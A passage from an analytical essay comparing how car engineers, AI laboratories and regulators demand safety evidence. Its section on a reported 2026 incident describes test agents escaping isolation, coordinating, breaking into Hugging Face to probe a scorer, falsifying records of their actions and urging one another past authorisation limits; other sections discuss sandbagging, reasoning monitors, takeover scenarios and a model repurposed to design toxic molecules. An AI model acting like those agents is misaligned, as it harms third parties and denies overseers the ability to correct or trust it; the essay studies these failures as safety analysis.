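| 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | About 15,000 |
| 1 million | 2 in a million | About 1.5 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 4 billion | About 12 billion |

These figures understate the evidence the second company needs, for two reasons. First, they count an injury as equal to a death. If a death is as bad as ten injuries, the limit falls to two in ten million, and the number of trials rises to 15 million. Second, they assume each trial covers the system's entire period of use. If the system will carry out 40 million tasks and each trial covers only one, then even with deaths and injuries counted equally, the probability per task has to be below one in 20 trillion, which would take about 60 trillion trials to show.

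The company might be able to run even 1.5 million trials. If each took an hour of computing and the company ran a thousand at once, they would take about two months. Getting reliable evidence from them is harder. The company can't run a trial in which the system really could kill a million people, so it has to use imitations, which the system may recognise. Trials that would all miss the same failure also aren't independent.

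Unlike the other company, the driving company can halve its expected injuries in two ways. It can halve the fault rate, which would take twice as many test miles to demonstrate, or correct faults in two weeks instead of four. A larger fleet cancels the benefit, since driving ten times as many miles would cause 20 injuries in the same four weeks. The company should therefore demand more evidence as it expands, unless it also corrects faults faster.

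The second company can't correct a disaster faster, but it may be able to limit its harm. If the company removes the system's access to anything it could use to harm more than 100 people, 150 good trials would meet the same standard. The company would then need strong evidence that the restriction holds.

### What expected loss leaves out

Many people would refuse to treat a two-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equivalent to two certain deaths. A million deaths at once could overwhelm the hospitals and governments that usually limit a disaster, so the harm may grow faster than the number of victims. If everyone died, there would also be no later generations. But someone who thinks each life counts equally might object to spending far more to prevent a death in a catastrophe than a death on the road. They could still count the knock-on effects as extra deaths, but they wouldn't give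 the catastrophe any weight beyond that.

Expected loss also doesn't account for who bears the risk. A robotaxi passenger gets a ride in return for some danger, while a cyclist nearby gets mainly the danger. Almost everyone exposed to a catastrophic system would, like the cyclist, face mainly the danger.

The calculation itself may also be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the probability of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the true probability is one in a thousand. The possible mistake contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or ten in a million, which is five times the limit in the example. Further trials of the same kind won't reduce this part of the risk, but independent reviewers or a different sort of evidence might.

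An error in the estimated risk of an ordinary driving fault hardly matters, because the operator will discover it once the cars are on the road. I would trust a rough estimate for a correctable fault more readily than a very precise one for a disaster that has never happened.

### Narrow tools and great severity

A narrow AI system could contribute to a million deaths. Biological design tools, for example, are trained on data such as protein structures or genetic sequences, and scientists use them to design molecules with the properties they want. These tools have no broad knowledge of the world and don't act on their own. They could help people find new medicines, but some could also help a skilled person design something dangerous.

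In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company reported that they had taken one of their narrow models, which normally steered away from toxic molecules, and set it to seek them instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them. The company had thought of the model only as a way to avoid harm, but found that it took little change to make it design harmful molecules.

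Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that chatbots and biological design tools carry different risks. A chatbot may help more people do harm that experts could already do. A design tool is useful mainly to people with training, but it might increase the maximum harm they could cause. If he is right, a system's breadth is a poor guide to how severe its harm could be, because the narrower tool makes the worst case worse.

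A user with bad intentions can cause harm with the tool even when it isn't deceptive and works exactly as its developers intended, on inputs much like its training data. Tests for accidental failure would not measure this risk, however many were run. The developers need to know what the tool can design and who will be able to use it.

Turning a design on a screen into a weapon would also take materials, a laboratory and considerable practical skill, and each of these gives other people a chance to intervene. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check what customers request. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that the checking software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and they worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of them. This is a fairly ordinary kind of resilience, though it depended on well-meaning people finding the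 weakness first.

Reversibility depends on how the developers release the tool. If it runs only on their own computers, they can withdraw it, much as an operator can withdraw a robotaxi. If they publish the network for anyone to download, they can't get the copies back. A protein-structure predictor may be safe to publish because its worst use isn't very bad. For a more dangerous tool, developers should probably decide who gets access before they release anything.

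### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data sets. The test measured how well the agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability. The company hadn't given them internet access or permission to attack anyone.

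Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the records on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

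The agents had a strangely minor motive for attacking Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they thought the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although OpenAI (2026) had said in July that they were after the solutions themselves. The scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

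The damage was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five data sets that seemed related to tests of this kind. They also obtained several of the platform's credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models. OpenAI said the agents also used four accounts on other services. The company had to isolate the model mainly responsible, pause some of its training and postpone its largest planned training run, which it described as a significant cost. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still called this the most severe activity of its kind the company had found.

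The delay before correction is more worrying than the damage. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how significant this was. They closed the routes they knew about, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had found new routes and re-established contact. OpenAI's own alarm went off 11 days later, on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

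These agents looked for ways around the restrictions, unlike a driving controller that keeps entering closed lanes, which doesn't try to get around its latest update. There is no sign that the agents had a lasting plan against OpenAI, but their workarounds make k hard to estimate for a capable agent, because developers may have to correct the same problem several times.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to mislead the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7% of the records they evaluated. People who investigate incidents use the same records, so even deception aimed at a scoring program could delay correction. The investigators in this case spent only six days at OpenAI, lacked data on some of the activity, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the rest. They also couldn't explain why many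 of the attacking agents had stopped early on 12 July, so it would be rash to credit anyone's safeguards for it.

OpenAI says its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, which it wasn't using in this test, would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the same kind of agent was over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Both findings come from the company and rely on hindsight, but they suggest that much of the risk came from the test conditions. For agents like these, some of the evidence and most of the safeguards have to be ready before testing begins, even though developers tend to think of testing as the safe stage before release.

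The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September, another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours. That is far better than 11 days, but an agent can still do a lot in two hours. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, or roughly 150 an hour. At that pace, an agent could take about 300 actions before anyone stopped it.

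IBTimes UK reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing, 27 of which OpenAI had made public. These were not necessarily successful attacks. The alleged targets include foreign government databases with sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has tested these claims. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. At least one other laboratory, Anthropic, has had its own incidents in cybersecurity tests.

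### Systems that ask for help

Stopping to ask before an unfamiliar decision delays a system but could prevent some irreversible mistakes. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees work by trying everything, which is acceptable only if the system can recover from any error. In 2025, the computer scientists Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell published a method that doesn't need this assumption because the system can ask a mentor what to do. They proved that, over time, the system's performance approaches the mentor's while the share of decisions it asks about falls towards zero.

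An operator wants something close to this from a robotaxi, which should ask its remote helpers many questions at first and few later. But the proof applies to the long run and assumes that the mentor gives good answers, which Waymo's remote helpers didn't always do. Plaut and Sarah Liaw have also studied systems that have nobody to ask and fall back on a safe action, such as doing nothing. The guarantee for these systems needs stronger assumptions, and a safe action has to exist.

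The system also has to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. Tu Trinh and colleagues tested this on CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Sophisticated methods for detecting unusual inputs did badly, probably because a level with the coin in a new place looks almost the same as any other. The agent did better with a much cruder rule, asking for help if it had spent a while on a level without finishing it.

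That rule would have suited the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which kept working for days on tasks nobody had solved. OpenAI says it is now training models to recognise broken tasks and ask for clarification or stop. Simple instructions may also help. Vamshi Bonagiri and colleagues told language-model agents that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out bad consequences. The agents' safety improved by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

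Asking is useful only if the agent asks someone entitled to answer. During the July attack, one agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised. Another agent told it to go ahead, and it did. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust such instructions. These measures would not stop a deceptively aligned system, which could choose not to ask. They might still prevent a great deal of harm from systems that are trying to do their task and have run into something they don't understand.

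### Critical tries and normal technology

In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith examines the claim that people must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time that AI systems could take power from humanity if they tried. Developers can learn from weaker systems before that point. But if the systems did try to take power, people would have no chance to learn from that failure and correct it, even though it is the one they most need to avoid.

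Carlsmith separates several ways of reaching that point. One system might be able to take over alone, or a group might if its members coordinated. A large number of systems might also take over without coordinating, if they all sought power at about the same time. He thinks it is plausible and worthwhile to ensure that no single system is ever in such a position. Groups are harder to rule out once superhuman agents work throughout the economy. In July, agents meant to work alone achieved things together that none could have achieved separately, so a developer who limits each agent's abilities doesn't necessarily limit what a thousand of them can do together.

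Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but slowly, as people found uses for them and institutions adapted. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent and that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

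Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, which means building society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever causes it. The checks on DNA orders are one example. Another is Hugging Face's own security team, which detected and stopped the agents before OpenAI got in touch. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose harms they expect to be familiar ones, such as inequality.

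The Hugging Face attack offers some support to each side. On the normal-technology view, a company ran a dangerous test with its monitoring switched off and ignored the warnings. Bonta describes it similarly, dismissing the "science fiction fantasies" and blaming a culture that puts growth before safety. The remedies are also mostly familiar, such as better isolation, faster alarms and clearer responsibility. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Both are personal judgments, and the incident doesn't provide a rate for calculating either one.

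The attack exposes a weakness in the argument from slow adoption. Society may have decades to adapt to products that hospitals and banks adopt cautiously, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was never a product, and it reached another company's computers from inside a laboratory before anyone had adopted it.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to put probabilities on it. A developer could agree that AI will most likely prove normal and still worry about a 1% chance that it won't, since in the worked comparison a probability thousands of times smaller is enough to justify caution. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply that nobody can estimate such a chance, and that measures based on it have real drawbacks. I find that persuasive against sweeping restrictions, but less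 so against monitoring an agent before giving it a hacking test, which would be sensible on either view.

### The cost of waiting

Demanding more evidence can lead to more deaths. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all of the many futures they modelled, and over 30 years in all of them. In some futures, the difference over 30 years was more than half a million lives.

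Some of the benefit comes from replacing human drivers sooner. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and self-driving cars that are 10% safer take over a quarter of the driving, they save 1,000 lives a year. Waiting ten years for a better car would mean 10,000 more deaths. The cars may also improve faster when they drive more, so starting early can lead to an excellent car sooner.

It would be hard to prove before release that a self-driving car was 10% safer than a human driver, because estimating a death rate that precisely takes billions of miles of driving. A regulator who followed Kalra and Groves would have to rely on injuries and other indirect evidence, allow the cars on the road, and be ready to withdraw them if the estimate proved wrong. This policy is reasonable because the cars can be withdrawn. But early deaths might turn the public against the technology, and some of the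 lives that early release was meant to save would then be lost.

The same reasoning applies to many uses of general systems. A model that helps doctors notice a disease, and whose advice they can check, may do more good now than a perfect one would in ten years. Its mistakes are visible and its makers can correct them. Refusing to release it until someone has ruled out every error would repeat the mistake Kalra and Groves describe.

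Whether to delay a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose a year's delay would cause 100,000 deaths because new medicines arrive later. If the possible disaster would kill a million people, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of disaster by at least ten percentage points. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, cutting the probability by one in 80,000 is enough. Someone who thinks such a disaster is impossible will count the 100,000 deaths but no lives saved.

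The delay also has to reduce the risk. A year spent learning how to inspect a system's reasoning might reduce it a lot, but repeating tests that the system can recognise as tests might not reduce it at all. If a company waits alone, a less careful rival may release a similar system in the meantime, and the public would then bear both the harm from the delay and the risk.

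## How carmakers, AI laboratories and laws grade caution

Most developers follow a technical standard, a company policy or a law rather than calculating an expected loss before each release. Each of these has its own rule for when more evidence is needed. Car engineers consider how badly a fault could hurt someone and whether a driver could prevent the injury. AI laboratories consider what a model can do. Lawmakers have relied on a system's purpose and the amount of computing used to train it.

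### Grading a fault in a car

ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, deals with failures in a car's electronics, such as a broken connection between a camera and a computer. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries or ones the victim may not survive. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm.

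Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D is the strictest. The standard sets out the combinations in a table, but for ratings of 1 or more a simple sum gives the same answers:

S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A

A score below 7 requires only ordinary quality management. One step down on any scale lowers the result by one level, so a fault that could kill may still get a low level if it is rare or easy to control.

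NHTSA published a worked example for lane centering, a feature that steers a car to keep it in its lane. One hazard is that the system steers too little and the car drifts out. Suppose this happens on a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h, and the car hits something solid beside the road. The severity is S3, and the exposure is E4 because cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in such conditions. If the driver has stopped paying attention, the controllability is C3. The sum is 10, so the hazard gets a D.

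An attentive driver lowers the same hazard's rating by two levels, to B. With severity and exposure unchanged, that corresponds to C1. The agency cited one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, and others in which drivers took some ten seconds to return their attention to the road. At 120 km/h, a car travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in ten. The opposite hazard, steering too far, gets a D even with an attentive driver, probably because a sudden swerve leaves little time to react.

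A higher level requires stricter design, testing and review. For random hardware failures, the target at level D is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, ten times stricter than at B or C. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need almost seven years to drive that many hours. Software mistakes don't occur at random, so the standard relies on careful development methods to prevent them.

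Driverless cars fit the scheme less well. NHTSA found no clear guidance on how to rate controllability when the car may not have a steering wheel, so its analysts assumed C3 for the two highest levels of automation. This is sensible, but controllability then no longer distinguishes one fault from another. The severity scale also stops at a fatal injury. A fault that kills one person and an update that makes 4,000 cars brake at once both get S3, although the second could do far more harm.

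### Working cars in unfamiliar conditions

When Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, their electronics were working. ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe when it works as designed, so NHTSA's example left out perception failures that weren't caused by electronic faults. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the remaining hazards, which arise when a function's design or ability isn't good enough for the situation. This makes it the main car standard for distribution shift, although it uses different terms.

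The standard's central term is "triggering condition", the feature of a situation that exposes a weakness. In one example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The weakness is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. In another, a system can't handle an uncommon road sign because its specification doesn't include the sign.

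Engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has thought of them. When they find a hazardous one, they can improve the system, restrict where it operates, or hand control to someone else. They also have to search for hazardous situations that nobody has listed and estimate how much risk remains. The 2022 edition extended this work to include watching for new problems on the road after release.

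A company can use traffic statistics to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. If it accepts one accident per million kilometres, it would need about three million kilometres without an accident to show with 95% confidence that it meets that limit, by the same formula that gave 300 approved trips. The standard does not set one limit for all companies, so a company with a lenient limit could follow every step and still need little evidence.

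UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, leaves even more to the developer. Its third edition added self-driving trucks in 2023. The developer has to produce a safety case for a particular use and environment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). But the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and has no pass mark, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

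Most of UL 4600 is a list of things a safety case should address. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Philip Koopman, one of the standard's creators, calls these "Did you think of that?" items. They include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. The list helps with distribution shift because it lets companies learn from each other's surprises. It can't include surprises that nobody has had yet, and GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* quotes the standard's warning that its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

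### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves, with identical versions under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, an approval in one member country is valid in the others. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains.

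The regulation under the 1958 treaty is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected wait of about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The rules will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. All the members that voted in June were in favour.

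A manufacturer will have to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives this level of driving as the standard in the January draft. It is higher than the average driver's level, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. The manufacturer will also need audited safety management, credible tests and a recorder in every car.

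The evidence is a safety case, in which the manufacturer identifies the hazards, shows how it has reduced them and describes the system's operational design domain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that after approval, the company must investigate and report dangerous incidents and revise its list of hazards accordingly. Regulators chose to rely more on these measures than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That choice seems right for a system that can fail in so many rare situations.

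The approach depends on inspectors who can judge a complicated argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a proposal for a UN working group, warned that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The group now exists, but GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) describes its reference document as unfinished. The document is due in June 2027, so the first approvals may come before the guidance on how to examine the cars' networks.

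### The laboratories' thresholds

The largest AI laboratories publish their own policies for dangerous models, which require stronger safeguards when a model's abilities cross a defined threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each area has two thresholds, High for a model that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and Critical for one that could open up new routes.

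OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks an area only if, among other conditions, the harm could also be instantaneous or impossible to remedy, so that people couldn't correct it in time. The car scale gives its highest severity rating to a single death. A faulty update to a robotaxi fleet that killed 300 people would get that same rating on the car scale, but would fall below OpenAI's thresholds.

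A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because agents can do harm before they are released, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work in a similar way. It had numbered safety levels, modelled on those of biological laboratories, and the company promised to pause if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons.

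A new version of Anthropic's safety policy took effect in February 2026. The company now publishes a roadmap for its safeguards and reports assessing how much risk its models pose. It also dropped its general promise to pause, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is easier to understand given the problem of less careful rivals, but it makes the required caution depend partly on competitors' progress, which doesn't affect how dangerous the model is.

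Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

| Laboratory and version | What raises caution | What the company then has to do | Deception and loss of control |
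|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dangerous abilities, such as helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons | Strengthen safeguards and argue in a published report that the risk is acceptable | Estimates the overall risk from misaligned models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | Have safeguards ready before release, or during development if Critical | Studies deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards, without thresholds |
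| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Protect the network from theft and review a safety case | Exploratory warning levels for reasoning that could get round human control |

Google DeepMind has the clearest trigger for added caution about deception. In February 2025, it proposed warning levels for a model that understands its situation and can act stealthily enough to get around basic oversight. At the first level, automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning might be enough. At the next, the model could undermine human control despite this monitoring, and researchers would need methods they don't yet have. The company calls this approach exploratory. The levels depend on what a model could do, so a model that had never tried to deceive anyone could still reach one.

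OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests, as something to study, but finding that a model can do it triggers no automatic response. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag undetected when told to. Every threshold in the framework relies on tests of ability, so a model that could hide its ability might be rated below all of them.

All of these companies sometimes raise their level of caution because they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. NHTSA's analysts did much the same when they assumed C3 for a car without a driver. This is a reasonable way to deal with ignorance, but it leaves a lot to judgment. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel chemical and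 biological weapons. Another company might have judged the same results differently.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on it that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

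In the April 2025 framework, a model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. If a model reaches that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for the level.

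OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the designation. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking, and only a small group of testers gets the model's full ability, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Crossing the highest threshold therefore restricted who could use the ability but did not prevent a public release. This approach is defensible if the main danger is a malicious customer. It does less about a model that causes harm on its own, because refusals only limit what users can get from the model.

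Soon afterwards, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported evidence of that other danger. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. The figure doesn't apply to the public product, which has the filters. Still, it measures how often a model does harm without being asked, which a rating of ability leaves out.

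OpenAI made the second decision on this kind of evidence. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had released the previous model even though it had a Critical rating for its capabilities.

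The second decision is closer to how an engineer would treat a car. Every car is able to drive at a pedestrian, so the engineer checks whether it will. The developer of a general system beyond human ability needs to check both ability and behaviour, because good behaviour in tests may be misleading and the model's ability limits how much harm a mistake could do. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets precise thresholds for ability but leaves behaviour largely to the judgment of the people who review the safeguards. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company said it would rewrite its safety rules, which gives it a chance to add thresholds for behaviour.

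### How the EU grades uses and models

The European Union's 2024 AI Act mainly grades systems by their use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and treats others as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or deciding who can get a loan. The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. A developer could therefore have all these duties for one product and almost none for another that uses the same network.

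This approach works less well for a general model, whose developer can't know every use in advance. The Act therefore has separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

6 × number of adjustable values in the network × number of pieces of text

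Training a network with 100 billion values on 20 trillion pieces of text, each roughly a word or part of one, would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the EU's threshold. Its developer would have to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the network from theft. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission that the model isn't dangerous, and the Commission can also apply these requirements to a model below the threshold. The EU addresses loss of control in general models through a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which names it as one of four risks to examine.

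Cars are mostly outside the EU's AI Act. European law has a separate approval system for vehicles, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply to them directly. The Commission only has to take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Software that manages road traffic as a safety component therefore counts as high-risk, while the software that drives a car doesn't carry the same duties. Vehicle approval is strict and already covers crashes, which makes this omission less serious.

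An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The lower American threshold for biology

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it and how it did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order did not ban any models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

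The order set a lower threshold for biology because a narrow model can be dangerous at a much smaller size than a chatbot. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, which is ten times the order's threshold for biology but only a tenth of the EU's threshold for general models. The order had no way to distinguish dangerous protein models from harmless ones, but it would at least have required developers to report both.

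### MIRI's draft agreement

The most restrictive of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

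The ban would apply to almost every leading language model of recent years. MIRI's *Summary* notes that GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed limit, and that about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. People could keep using existing models. Further training of a finished model would be limited to 10²³ operations, which would prevent a company from extending an old model indefinitely.

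The treaty would enforce these limits mainly by controlling chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore secretly pass the threshold for monitoring, but would have great difficulty reaching the threshold for the ban.

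The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods could let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues explicitly exempt "safe, narrow AI activities, such as self-driving cars" from these restrictions. The summary also lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as permitted applications. So the organisation most worried about general systems is willing to leave driving controllers largely alone.

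The exception applies only to the limits on research. A company could keep working on driving, but it would still seem to need special permission for a single training run above 10²⁴ operations. The treaty's technical body could authorise some specialised runs. Cars might qualify, though the summary lists safety and medicine among its examples and not cars.

The treaty faces much larger obstacles than this. It would allow cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort against anyone building superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. Someone who doubts that present methods lead to extinction will think it requires far too great a sacrifice. But the exception for cars still shows that even a very pessimistic view of general AI doesn't imply the same restrictions on every AI system.

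### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

Computing power has practical advantages as a trigger. In *Chapter 8* of a long essay against building human-level general AI, Aguirre (2025) argues that officials can count and audit it with little ambiguity. Software crosses borders at no cost, but specialised chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Unlike uranium, chips can also have security features built in. A regulator could require chips that work only in a known location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a certain number of operations until someone renews their licence.

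Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a more modest case in 2024, arguing that compute works well as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training begins and a high threshold spares small companies. Regulators would then use tests of the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs. Even a crude filter can be useful, since a harmless model that exceeds the threshold only has to undergo some tests.

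Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier because of better data and methods. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer during use, which a count of training operations leaves out.

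Better methods can greatly reduce the compute a model needs. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today could be matched in two years with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁴. A fixed threshold would cover only the first model, although both could do the same things.

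MIRI proposes to let a technical body update the compute thresholds and to restrict research into more efficient training. This is logical, but it gives up much of what made compute attractive to regulate. Inspectors can count chips without knowing what anyone is thinking. To restrict research, they would have to interview scientists, rely on whistleblowers, and sometimes decide whether a paper about efficient driving software also helps people train general models.

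The critics' case is strongest against using compute alone to decide what is safe. Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a small toxic-molecule model is, and it doesn't show whether a large model is honest. The defenders' case is stronger when compute is used to decide who has to answer questions before training begins, because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested.

### A general model in a car

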